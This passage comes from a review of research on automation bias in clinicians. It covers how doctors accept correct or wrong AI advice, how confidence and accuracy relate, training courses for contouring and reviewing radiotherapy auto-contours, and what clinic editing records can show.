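| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians gave an effective drug to about ten fewer patients in the "less sensitive" group, which would have meant about five fewer recoveries per physician. In the second, they believed that an ineffective drug worked.

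Part of the explanation is that the physicians' treatment choices limited what they could learn. With the effective drug, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without it. The ratings for that group were close to 70 in both experiments, and the recovery rate among treated patients was 70%. Perhaps the physicians judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered and gave little thought to the rest. In the second experiment, though, they left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and could see that most of those recovered too.

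Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. The final ratings are much harder to defend, because they came after the results for 60 patients.

The AI was never right in these experiments, so they can't compare the effects of good and bad advice. They also can't show whether physicians were overconfident, because the physicians did not rate their confidence in each decision. Physicians in the first experiment did rate how reliable the AI seemed, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Those ratings did not predict how strongly a physician followed the labels, so stated trust was again a poor predictor of behaviour.

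### Citations and traffic lights

The way software presents its advice affects how readily doctors accept it, but a presentation that makes good advice more convincing can do the same for bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model's answers came with sources, and participants judged whether each source supported the answer.

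Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time when it came without a supporting source and 77% of the time when it came with one. Physicians who had been right resisted the model's wrong answer 92% of the time when it came without a supporting source but only 35% when it came with one.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often each situation arises. Let a be the number of cases in which the doctor is wrong and the model is right, and b the number in which the doctor is right and the model is wrong. Then

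net change in right answers = (0.77 − 0.34)a − (0.92 − 0.35)b = 0.43a − 0.57b

The more persuasive advice improves accuracy overall if a is more than about 1.3 times b. In the Barrett's trial, a was 240 and b was 70, so the more persuasive advice would improve accuracy there. It would reduce accuracy for a very good doctor using a mediocre model.

These percentages don't quite show the effect of adding a source, because participants decided for themselves which sources counted as support. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's conclusions did not remove the effect.

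A more promising approach is to warn doctors about particular answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. All 72 physicians had some training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

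The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, together with an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Reviewers then marked each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

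The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9), a useful improvement from a simple change, although the true effect could be small. The result combines cases with flawed and sound recommendations, so the warnings might have helped physicians reject errors, accept good advice, or both. The higher score also doesn't show that physicians' confidence was better calibrated.

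It's also unclear whether the physicians became more critical or merely moved their trust from one model to a panel of three. If they mostly followed the colours, they would be misled whenever all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake and showed green. An uncertainty map built from ten similar networks has the same weakness, though models from different families should share fewer errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier study by the same group, randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive either error-free recommendations or ones with deliberate errors. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, which was optional. The physicians exposed to the errors reasoned significantly worse.

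### Does AI raise confidence more than accuracy?

A common worry is that AI raises doctors' confidence more than their accuracy. Most of these experiments can't test this directly because they recorded confidence on rating scales, such as the 0 to 9 scale in the Barrett's trial, which can't be compared with accuracy rates.

Some evidence suggests that AI can change clinicians' confidence without a matching change in accuracy. The endoscopists lost confidence but not accuracy when they lost the software. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) followed up the X-ray study using only correct advice, again varying whether it seemed to come from an AI or a person. The AI label raised radiologists' confidence by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but their accuracy was only about 3% higher, which could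 be chance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reading mammograms sometimes changed their confidence without changing their reading. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first impression, which suggests that they had been reassured without looking again.

Other results point the opposite way. In the same follow-up, some participants saw the abnormality marked on the X-ray, which made the physicians who weren't radiologists nearly 6% more accurate but had little effect on their confidence. In *Optical Biopsy of Dysplasia in Barrett’s Oesophagus Assisted by Artificial Intelligence*, a study of microscopic images of the gullet, gastroenterologists with AI support performed better and made more high-confidence diagnoses. The law school experiment that paid people for accurate self-estimates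 did measure performance and confidence in the same units, and ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by almost the same amount.

So the claim doesn't hold as a general rule. When the advice is right, it usually makes doctors more accurate, and much of any extra confidence is deserved. The danger is when the advice is wrong. In the Barrett's trial, accuracy fell by 10 points on videos with wrong advice, and there was no sign that endoscopists became less confident when they abandoned a correct answer. Because these cases are a minority, confidence and accuracy can both rise on average, which hides the harm.

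Physicians' doubts about bad advice in the first X-ray study are some evidence against even this narrower claim. Reviewers are more likely to feel doubtful about an error they have some chance of seeing, which might explain why the two studies' results differ. The X-ray researchers chose which advice to make wrong, so some of the errors fell on X-rays that a doctor could read correctly. The endoscopy software made its own mistakes, often on videos that also fooled people.

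### Novices and experts

Experience only partly protects doctors from bad advice. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested score for how suspicious each one was. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

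| Readers | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Chest X-rays: other physicians | about 75% | about 38% |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Barrett's videos: non-experts | 81.4% | 36.6% |
| Barrett's videos: experts | 80.8% | 33.3% |

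The three groups of mammogram readers performed almost equally well when the software's advice was correct. When it was wrong, one group was more than twice as good as another at catching the error, a difference that a department would miss if it tested readers only on cases the software got right. Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

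Experts in the Barrett's trial did no better than non-experts when the software was wrong. The two groups may not have differed much, since experts averaged 15 years of practice and 71 Barrett's patients a year, compared with 10 years and 60 patients for non-experts. The paper also counts only 4 experts among the 22 endoscopists (18%) but attributes 27% of the judgements to them, which is slightly puzzling.

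With that caution, the comparison suggests that the software helped experts less than non-experts. Without it, experts were right 71% of the time and non-experts 68%. With it, experts reached 74% and non-experts 75%. The experts had lost their lead but were still more confident. They seem to have gained less because they were more reluctant to take good advice. When the software was right and their own diagnosis had been wrong, experts corrected themselves 28% of the time and non-experts 38%.

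This fits older research on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites 1992 work by Lee and Moray showing that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. People who are confident in their own skill rely less on the machine, so they avoid more of its errors but also reject more of its correct advice. An expert's self-confidence therefore makes them a better reviewer only if they are better than the software at the case in front of them.

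A paper published in *Radiology* in August 2026 found a similar split for language models. When the model gave a good rationale, readers of chest scans accepted more of its correct advice, but they could also be led to rely on its wrong suggestions. The researchers think expertise may protect against persuasive but wrong arguments, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. But novices have the most to gain from good advice. In the X-ray follow-up, physicians who weren't radiologists performed about as well as radiologists when the advice came with a mark on the image.

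### From a diagnosis to a contour

Clinicians reviewing contours will probably make both kinds of mistake, accepting some bad output and rejecting some good output. Unlike a doctor judging a single diagnosis, they can make both on the same contour. For example, if an auto-contour of a tumour leaves out tissue at the top and on the left, a clinician might fix the top, miss the left, and move a correct border at the bottom by 2 mm.

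A single confidence rating for that contour would mean little, because a colleague who read "I'm 90% sure this is acceptable" couldn't tell whether the remaining doubt concerned the top, the left or the bottom. The rating could also rise without good reason, since finding and fixing one error may make the clinician feel that the check has worked. None of these experiments tested that, because a clinician can't partly correct a wrong diagnosis.

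The consequences of rejecting good advice also differ. Rejecting a correct diagnosis leaves the patient with a wrong one, but moving a good contour slightly often does no harm, because several borders are acceptable. The endoscopists' most harmful habit was their reluctance to take good advice. In contouring, the same habit would mostly waste time, unless the clinician replaced a good border with a clearly worse one beside a steep fall in dose. The most worrying mistake in contouring is accepting a bad border next to the tumour.

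A clinician reviewing a contour can compare it directly with the scan underneath, whereas physicians in the drug experiments could check a label only against the outcomes. Anyone who looks at the right slice can see a windpipe inside an oesophagus contour. But a blurred tumour edge is more like the difficult endoscopy videos, where people and software are likely to fail on the same cases.

In other respects, reviewing AI advice is harder in the clinic than in the experiments. The advice was wrong in about 15% of cases in the Barrett's trial, 25% in the first X-ray study, 30% in the main part of the mammogram study and 50% in the trial of warnings. A reviewer who sees a serious contour error once in a hundred patients has far less reason to stay alert. Feedback in the clinic is also slower and less complete. The physicians in the drug experiments learned the outcome within seconds and still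 kept believing the labels. An oncologist may wait years to learn that a tumour has come back, and may never find out that a missed strip of contour was the cause.

The two ratios could be adapted for contours if researchers scored each part of the border separately. Each clinician would contour a scan by hand and, some weeks later, review a draft with planted errors. For each part, the researchers could compare the clinician's own line, the draft and the final version with the range experts consider acceptable. This would show where the clinician gave up a good line for a bad one, and where they kept their own mistake despite a better draft. Rating confidence in every part would take too long, but clinicians could mark the part they trust least, and the researchers could check how often the remaining errors were there.

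## Training studies of confidence and competence

The ideal study would train clinicians, in person, live online or at their own pace, to review auto-contoured tumours, and would measure both their confidence and their performance. A narrow PubMed search found no such study, but one may exist. Most of the closest studies either taught clinicians to draw contours and asked how confident they felt about drawing them, or taught them about auto-contouring without testing whether they could catch its mistakes.

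### Two courses on drawing target volumes

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the precision and uniformity of clinical target volume delineation*, came closest to measuring both confidence and skill. They ran a course on cervical cancer for 45 radiation oncologists in China, who had 12 years of experience on average. The oncologists drew the clinical target volume for two patients, one having radiotherapy as her main treatment and the other after surgery. An expert then explained common errors in those two cases and demonstrated the correct contours, and the oncologists drew both again.

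The oncologists' average confidence in contouring independently rose from 3.24 to 4.12 out of 5. Their contours also improved, with the average Dice score against the expert reference rising from 0.81 to 0.84 for the first patient and from 0.78 to 0.81 for the second. But they had just watched an expert contour the same scans, so some of the improvement may have come from memory, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

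The confidence figures come from only 17 of the 27 oncologists who filled in the questionnaire. The researchers excluded the other 10, some of them because their answers were already at the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 5 out of 5 can't report a gain, so leaving these people out makes the average gain look larger. It also removes the oncologists most likely to be overconfident.

Gu and colleagues found that oncologists whose confidence rose more also tended to improve their Dice scores more (a correlation of 0.45). This is better evidence that confidence and skill rose together than a separate average for each would be. But the correlation combines 30 results from the two patients, and there were 17 valid questionnaires, so most of the oncologists must have been counted twice.

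The results for separate parts of the target are even less certain. Before the course, oncologists who rated themselves highly on the cervix region tended to draw it worse. After the course, those who rated themselves highly tended to draw it better. This finding rests on 11 people, so it is weak evidence that the course improved self-awareness. The researchers also tested 84 correlations, comparing self-ratings with seven measures of contour quality in four regions before the course, after it, and for the change between the two. About four of these would look significant by chance, and the paper describes six.

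*A New Remote Classroom Approach to Contouring Training for Pelvic Malignancies* (Liu, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger course, which taught common contouring errors in ten live online sessions. It enrolled 276 people, nearly all of them oncologists or trainees from Southeast Asia. Among the 144 who completed the surveys before and after the course, average confidence rose from 2.92 to 3.67 out of 5, and average knowledge test scores rose from 4.47 to 6.53 out of 10.

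For each test question, participants chose from four contours, one correct and three with common mistakes, instead of drawing their own. This is closer to reviewing than drawing is, because participants have to recognise a bad contour. It is still easier than real review, because they know that exactly one contour is correct and can compare all four. Guessing would score 2.5 on average. After the course, participants still picked a faulty contour on about a third of the questions, while their confidence in contouring "without ANY errors" had risen for every type of cancer.

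### Teaching clinicians who edit auto-contours

The ELAISA trial studied teaching and auto-contouring together. Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*, recruited 97 radiation oncologists from 23 hospitals in low- and middle-income countries. They randomly assigned each hospital's oncologists either to draw eight head and neck organs by hand or to edit auto-contours of the same organs.

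Everyone then attended a teaching session on contouring guidelines and contoured a new patient with the same method as before. Two weeks later, and again about six months after that, both groups contoured another patient using the software. Three experts produced the reference contours without seeing the software's versions, which avoids a problem in many editing studies.

Before the teaching, the software raised the median Dice score by 0.10 for the mouth cavity, by 0.07 for the parotid (a salivary gland) and by smaller amounts for three other organs. It also prevented most gross errors. About 2.5% of hand-drawn contours had a Dice score below 0.4, compared with 0.2% of edited auto-contours, and in five cases someone drawing by hand missed the organ completely.

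The teaching did less. After it, scores rose clearly for only two organs, the mouth cavity and the thyroid, and they did so in both groups:

| Change after the teaching session | Drawn by hand | Edited auto-contours |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth cavity: median Dice | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Mouth cavity: active contouring time | +1.4 minutes | −1.1 minutes |
| Thyroid: median Dice | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Thyroid: active contouring time | +1.6 minutes | −1.0 minutes |

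Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that oncologists who had just learned the guidelines saw less to change because the software already followed them. Knowing when to leave a contour alone is a useful reviewing skill, and the shorter editing times are some evidence that the teaching improved it.

But the trial can't show that the teaching caused these changes. Both groups had the teaching, and both moved on to new patients afterwards. If the new patients' thyroids were easier to outline, scores would have risen in both groups anyway. Random assignment makes only the comparison between software and hand drawing reliable.

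Two thirds of the participants accepted at least one auto-contour without editing it, for a total of 335 unedited contours. Rasmussen and colleagues report this as 24% of the auto-contours, but 335 is 24% of those in the last two rounds alone, so the share across all four rounds was probably nearer 16%. Only 30% of the unedited contours scored above the average for that patient and group, which suggests that colleagues who edited them usually ended up closer to the experts. Rasmussen and colleagues mention automation bias as one possible explanation, but they did not measure participants' confidence or plant errors in the auto-contours. They say it is unknown how wrong an auto-contour has to be before clinicians notice and go back to drawing by hand.

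Another 2026 study, Almanac's *Educational Impact of a National Training Webinar on AI-based Automatic Contouring*, evaluated a live online session that taught staff how auto-contouring software learns, how researchers score it, and why a person has to check its output. Among the 28 people tested before and after the session, the median score rose from 3.5 to 5.0 out of 5. At least half got full marks afterward, so the test was too easy to show who understood the material best. It also tested only knowledge of concepts, and staff who understand the concepts can still miss part of a tumour.

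### Checking a colleague's contour

One course did include practice at reviewing, although on contours drawn by people. In *Impact of peer review in reducing uncertainty* (Mercieca, Pan and colleagues, 2020), 22 trainee oncologists each drew the target volume for a lung cancer, checked a colleague's contour, and then discussed the contours with two consultant oncologists and a radiologist.

Six trainees correctly made a major change, by adding tumour that the colleague had left out or removing healthy tissue. One trainee missed a major error, and another introduced one by cutting out part of the tumour. If the six corrected errors and the one missed error were the only major errors in the original contours, the trainees caught six of seven, but with so few errors the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97%. Checking did not make the contours more alike. Their typical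 spread around the expert reference was 0.33 cm before the check and 0.38 cm after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Trainees' confidence in contouring rose after the course, but the trainee who cut out part of the tumour may not have felt more confident about that decision. The trainees completed the questionnaire after the whole course, including the discussion with the experts, which they named as one of its most valuable parts and which may have corrected some of their mistakes. They also rated their confidence in drawing contours, so even this course doesn't show whether they became more confident reviewers.

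| Course | Format | Practice | Feedback | Confidence | Skill or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | Lectures and live demonstration | Drew the same two patients before and after | Expert explained common errors in both | 3.24 → 4.12 out of 5 | Dice 0.81 → 0.84 and 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Pelvic cancers | Ten live online sessions | Worked examples | Live questions and answers | 2.92 → 3.67 out of 5 | Knowledge test 4.47 → 6.53 out of 10 |
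| ELAISA | One teaching session | Drew or edited eight organs on four patients | No access to the expert contours | Not measured | Higher Dice for two organs out of eight |
| Auto-contouring webinar | One live online session | None reported | None reported | None reported | Knowledge test 3.5 → 5.0 out of 5 |
| Lung cancer peer review | Short talks and workshops | Drew one contour and checked a colleague's | Discussion with experts | Rose | Six correct major edits, one wrong edit, one missed error |

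The table can't be used to rank the courses, because they taught different people different things and measured the results differently.

### What a rise in confidence can't show

When confidence rises, it may move closer to accuracy or further away. Suppose four clinicians all take the same course, and each one's average confidence in their decisions rises from 60% to 75%:

| Clinician | Accuracy before → after | Gap before → after | Calibration |
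|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% → 75% | −15 → 0 points | Better |
| B | 60% → 60% | 0 → +15 points | Worse |
| C | 60% → 75% | 0 → 0 points | Unchanged |
| D | 45% → 65% | +15 → +10 points | Slightly better |

A confidence questionnaire would give the same result for all four clinicians. Clinician A was underconfident and needed only reassurance, while B learned nothing and became overconfident. C gained both skill and matching confidence, the most useful combination, but was no better calibrated than before.

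Measuring skill as well as confidence helps only if the two scales can be compared. In the pelvic course, the reported rises were 26% for confidence and 46% for knowledge. These figures don't show that knowledge was catching up with confidence, because the percentages depend on where each scale starts. If the confidence scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same answers would give a rise of 39%.

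Confidence can also rise quickly. *Using advanced information and communication technologies to advance oncology education in Africa* reports that participants became markedly more confident in contouring after a single one-hour webinar. The paper describes this as a change in how they perceived their abilities, and suggests that it might make them more willing to take further training. That is a reasonable aim for an introductory session, but increased confidence would be a poor reason to let someone approve contours alone.

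*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) found large gains in test scores and confidence among general practitioners and hospital internists, but it doesn't show how much the training contributed. The study tested 326 physicians from 39 countries on diagnosis, treatment and patient counselling. The physicians then took a 90-minute online course on using AI and sat a second test of similar difficulty, this time with ChatGPT. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%.

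Every physician had both the course and ChatGPT for the second test, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The physicians also became more confident in AI's accuracy and in using it with patients. This confidence is mostly trust in the tool, and it doesn't show whether they could tell which of their answers were wrong. A physician who copied every answer from ChatGPT could have scored higher and trusted it more without learning any medicine.

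### AI during training and AI during practice

Two experiments separated these effects and measured confidence on every case. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to tell cancerous from benign lung nodules on CT scans. The trainees were new to this kind of diagnosis. They attended a one-hour lecture, watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases, then diagnosed 30 new scans and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10.

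In the first experiment, each of the 336 trainees had AI help during the workshop, while diagnosing, during both, or not at all. In the workshop, the AI outlined the nodule, estimated the chance that it was cancer, and listed features such as its volume and density. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the correct diagnoses, and the AI alone got 25 of the 30 test scans right (83%).

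He and colleagues converted the 1 to 10 ratings to a scale from 50% to 100% and calculated the difference between each trainee's average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction:

| First experiment | Accuracy | Cancers detected | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% | 79% | 13.6 points |
| AI in training only | 71.0% | 75% | 10.2 points |
| AI while diagnosing only | 75.5% | 71% | 7.6 points |
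| AI in both | 81.3% | 83% | 6.2 points |

Trainees who had AI in the workshop scored about 3 percentage points higher when they later worked without it, so AI can help people learn a skill they then use alone. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy also shrank by 3.4 points, but it would shrink by about that much if overconfident trainees became slightly more accurate and stayed just as confident. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show whether they became better at judging themselves. Measuring the gap also requires an assumption about how to convert confidence ratings into percentages, since a trainee who answers 1 out of 10 may not mean "50% sure".

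The third row shows why average calibration is a poor measure of safety. Trainees who had AI only while diagnosing were more accurate and better calibrated than those without it, but they missed more cancers. Their averages were still better because they misdiagnosed fewer benign nodules as cancer. A hospital that looked only at accuracy and calibration would have counted this as a success.

The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, tested whether people can learn from AI while using it. One group had AI for the first 15 scans only. On the remaining 15, this group got 87.7% right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. A third group had seen only the outlined nodule and its cancer probability in the workshop, without the list of features. It got 82.4% right on the same 15 scans, so trainees could learn something even from a brief AI output.

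The calibration results in this experiment are weaker. The gap was 6.6 points in the group that had used AI and 9.3 points in the group that never had it. But with only 15 scans per person to measure accuracy, luck alone can produce an average gap of up to about 9 points in people who are perfectly calibrated. This effect shrinks as accuracy rises, so the more accurate group would look better calibrated even if its self-knowledge hadn't changed, which could explain much of the difference. In the third group, accuracy rose by nearly 5 points while the gap stayed about the same, at 9.6.

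He and colleagues also simulated second opinions by taking the majority answer from groups of three trainees. Groups of trainees who had learned with AI got 73.3% right, 6.4 points below the 79.7% expected if their mistakes had been independent. The shortfall was 5.1 points among trainees who had never had AI. The difference is small, but a department that relies on peer review should care whether its training leads everyone to make the same mistakes.

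### Does learning to draw improve reviewing?

Gu and colleagues argue that contouring courses prepare clinicians to supervise auto-contouring software. This is plausible because both tasks depend on knowing where the borders belong. In ELAISA, scores rose for the same two organs whether oncologists drew the contours or edited them, as we would expect if Gu and colleagues are right. Differences between the patients might also explain this result.

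But the cervical cancer course did not include reviewing auto-contours. Drawing contours gives little practice in searching a finished outline for errors, deciding which errors are worth correcting, or spotting mistakes typical of software.

The lung nodule experiments provide some evidence that people can get better at a task without getting better at rejecting bad output. Among trainees who had AI while diagnosing, those who had also trained with it disagreed with it less often when it was right (15.5% of cases compared with 22.8%). There was no sign that the training helped them reject wrong answers, which both groups did about two thirds of the time. However, that comparison used only five scans on which the AI was wrong, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

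He and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion, because the trainees who had trained with AI rejected its wrong answers more often when the researchers counted only probabilities of at least 95% as a prediction of cancer. This cut-off is misleading because, if the AI gave a real cancer a 90% probability, the analysis counted it as wrongly calling the nodule benign. The analysis then counted a trainee who answered "cancer" as having overruled the AI, even though the trainee may have simply followed the 90% shown on the screen.

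Confidence could transfer from drawing to reviewing more easily than skill does. An oncologist who feels much better at drawing the uterus after a course may reasonably assume they are also better at checking a drawing of it. If the course taught them the anatomy but not how to find missing slices, they would check with more confidence and still overlook the same errors. No experiment on these courses has tested this directly. Testing it would require training one group to draw and another to review, then giving both groups both tasks.

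### Correcting people's self-confidence

Researchers have also tried to correct people's confidence directly. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with people recruited online, who did not have to be clinicians. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence as a percentage between 50 and 100.

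The researchers grouped predictions by stated confidence and measured the average mismatch:

ECE = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ |fⱼ − cⱼ|

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the same symbols as the calibration score C, but takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy instead of squaring it. The reviewer in the earlier example, who was overconfident by 5 points on 80 contours and by 10 points on 20, would have an ECE of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

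In the first experiment, 94 people made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Those with poorer calibration made more mistakes both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The correlations were moderate (0.40 and 0.34) and don't show that poor calibration caused the mistakes, because people who were bad at the task might have done badly on all three measures.

The second experiment removed the AI and compared three ways of correcting confidence with no correction, using 241 people:

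| Method | What participants did | Calibration | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Named facts that pointed to the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Better | More mentally demanding |
| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer, worth real money | No clear change | Hard to use in serious decisions |
| Feedback | Did 20 practice cases, saw the right answers, and learned whether they tended to be over- or underconfident | Better | Takes extra time and needs known answers |

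All three methods also made people more accurate. The feedback group practised on 20 extra cases with the right answers, which the other groups did not get, so they may have become better at guessing incomes as well as at judging their own guesses. Thinking of the opposite answer involved no extra cases, so its benefit is harder to explain by practice.

People who received no correction had the worst calibration, but they were more likely than people in the feedback or think-the-opposite groups to say that their confidence was appropriate. Effective training may therefore leave people less satisfied with their own judgment. A department that compared courses by asking staff whether they now felt able to judge their own accuracy could choose the wrong one.

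In the third experiment, participants worked with the AI again, and 57 of the 117 had the feedback session first. Ma and colleagues found that these 57 were better calibrated, more often followed whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI, and gave more correct final answers. They rejected less of the AI's good advice but accepted its bad advice about as often as the other group, which is a serious limitation for contour review. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the feedback group had more practice, while the other group had only a few demonstration cases.

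Some of this could still work in a clinic. Before approving a contour next to a steep fall in dose, a reviewer could ask, "If this is wrong, where is the error most likely to be?" and look there. That would take too long for every organ, but it might be worthwhile for the target and the one or two organs beside it. Unlike general advice to be less confident, the question also gives the reviewer a specific place to check.

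### Lectures, planted errors and individual feedback

Lectures can teach a department's protocol, correct an outdated idea of where a border belongs, and reach hundreds of people cheaply. They are much worse at showing clinicians which errors they themselves miss. Someone who watches an expert point out a missing slice will probably find the error obvious, and may conclude that they would have seen it too. This could raise their confidence without improving their detection of errors.

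Practice on planted errors, like those proposed earlier for experiments, would test that belief, especially if clinicians stated their confidence in each decision. Because the trainer knows the answers, clinicians could learn in an afternoon about failures they might otherwise see only once a year. The Royal College of Radiologists' proposed collections of faulty auto-contours would be a good source of realistic examples.

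Clinicians would also need to see what they missed. Otherwise, someone who approves a faulty contour would finish the exercise believing it was sound, and the practice might strengthen their overconfidence. The most useful feedback would probably show the error on the scan alongside the clinician's stated confidence. *Prospective International Pilot Study Evaluating the Efficacy of a Self-Guided Contouring Teaching* (Abugideiri, Schreibmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a self-guided module with built-in feedback for 18 oncology residents in Ethiopia, who contoured three practice cases after watching a lecture. The module taught residents to draw contours, but software could give similar feedback on planted errors.

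A personal calibration score needs more caution. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and always says "80% sure", there is still about a 40% chance that their accuracy on 20 practice contours will differ from 80% by at least 10 points through luck alone. If their score is low, telling them that they are overconfident could worsen their already good judgment of their own work. With so few cases, it is safer to show reviewers their individual mistakes than to label them overconfident.

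Planted errors could also teach clinicians to expect too many errors. Suppose one kind of bulge appears in 60% of faulty contours and 10% of sound ones. A contour with the bulge has an 86% chance of being faulty in a training set where half the contours are faulty, but only a 24% chance in a clinic where 5% are. A clinician who still relied on the odds from training would be far too sure that contours with the bulge were faulty and would edit many good ones. Trainers could reduce this problem by telling clinicians how common errors are in the clinic and by following the concentrated practice with a longer set in which errors are rare.

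The evidence for training clinicians on planted errors is indirect. Trainees in the peer-review course caught most of the major errors they are known to have faced, and feedback improved calibration in the income experiment, but neither result shows that this training would make oncologists better at reviewing auto-contours. It is still more likely to help than another lecture, mainly because clinicians practise the task they will have to do.

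### In person, online or self-paced

Cacicedo, Navarro-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review of educational interventions to improve contouring in radiotherapy*, found 16 studies with 370 participants in total. Five used on-site courses, eight used online courses and two combined the two. All three approaches seemed to help, but only three studies were randomised and only one followed participants for more than six months. Cacicedo and colleagues concluded that nobody knew which format worked best or how much any of them changed daily practice.

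Liu and colleagues interpret the same review as showing that the format made no difference to how much learners improved, which goes further than the review's own conclusion. If one course improves contours online and another improves them in a classroom, both formats can work, but one might still work much better.

Later studies do little to settle the question. ELAISA was randomised and followed oncologists for six months, which addresses two of the review's complaints, but it compared software with hand drawing and gave everybody the same teaching. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of 37 people at three centres who found virtual hands-on training more helpful than virtual lectures. This fits the case for practice, but opinions of a course are weak evidence of what people learned. Yuen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of web-based open-source radiotherapy delineation software*,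 compared web-based training in drawing organs with one-to-one coaching, but with nine newly qualified radiotherapists they could have detected only a very large difference.

*Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI* describes a more promising design for a different task, measuring a short section of the urethra. Participants first measured 20 test cases without feedback and rated their confidence for each one. One group then studied written instructions for a week, another worked through 40 practice cases over a month with feedback on each, and a third had expert-led training. Recording confidence for each case would let researchers check whether people became better at recognising their own mistakes.

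Even this design does not separate format from practice, because the group with written instructions had no training cases. If the self-study group did better, the reason could be the 40 cases or the feedback, and the same cases might work just as well in a classroom. To isolate the effect of format, a study would have to give every group the same faulty auto-contours and the same corrections, and change only the setting. A department choosing a course today should therefore focus less on whether it is online than on how many faulty contours each clinician will review and whether anyone will show them the ones they missed.

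## Editing records and surveys from clinics that use auto-contouring

A clinic that uses auto-contouring can study its reviewers without setting them a test. If it saves each unedited auto-contour, it can measure how much the clinician changed before approving it. It can do this for every patient, for years, while clinicians work under their usual pressures. However, these records don't show whether a contour needed editing.

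### Two reviewers with the same editing rate

Clinics can measure edits with the Dice coefficient, but two other measures follow the line more closely. Surface Dice is the share of the two contours' surfaces that lie within a chosen distance of each other, such as 2 mm. Added path length is the length of line in the approved contour that wasn't in the auto-contour, so someone had to draw it. Dividing by the size of the structure makes organs comparable:

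normalised added path length = length of new line / total length of approved line

An unedited contour scores 0. If the approved outline totals 1,000 mm across all slices and 150 mm of it is new, the score is 0.15.

The share of contours a reviewer edits doesn't show how many errors the reviewer caught. Suppose the software makes an important error in 10 of every 100 contours. One reviewer fixes those 10 and edits no others. Another fixes 1 and changes 9 that were already fine. Both edited 10 contours in 100, but the second approved 9 errors. Light editing is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software is good, that the reviewer sensibly ignores differences too small to affect the dose, or that the reviewer hardly looked.

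People therefore interpret similar records in opposite ways. Researchers who presented at ESTRO in 2026 compared auto-contours with clinician-adjusted versions over 33 months. For most structures, fewer than 2% of contours differed by more than the researchers' strict limits, which they took as a sign that the software performed well. It may have, but the percentage would have been even lower if the clinicians had stopped editing altogether. For a set of thin throat muscles, about 20% of contours exceeded the limits. The researchers attributed this mainly to the difficulty of correcting structures that are thin compared with a voxel. The average dose to these muscles barely changed, so a large edit to a contour can make little difference to the patient.

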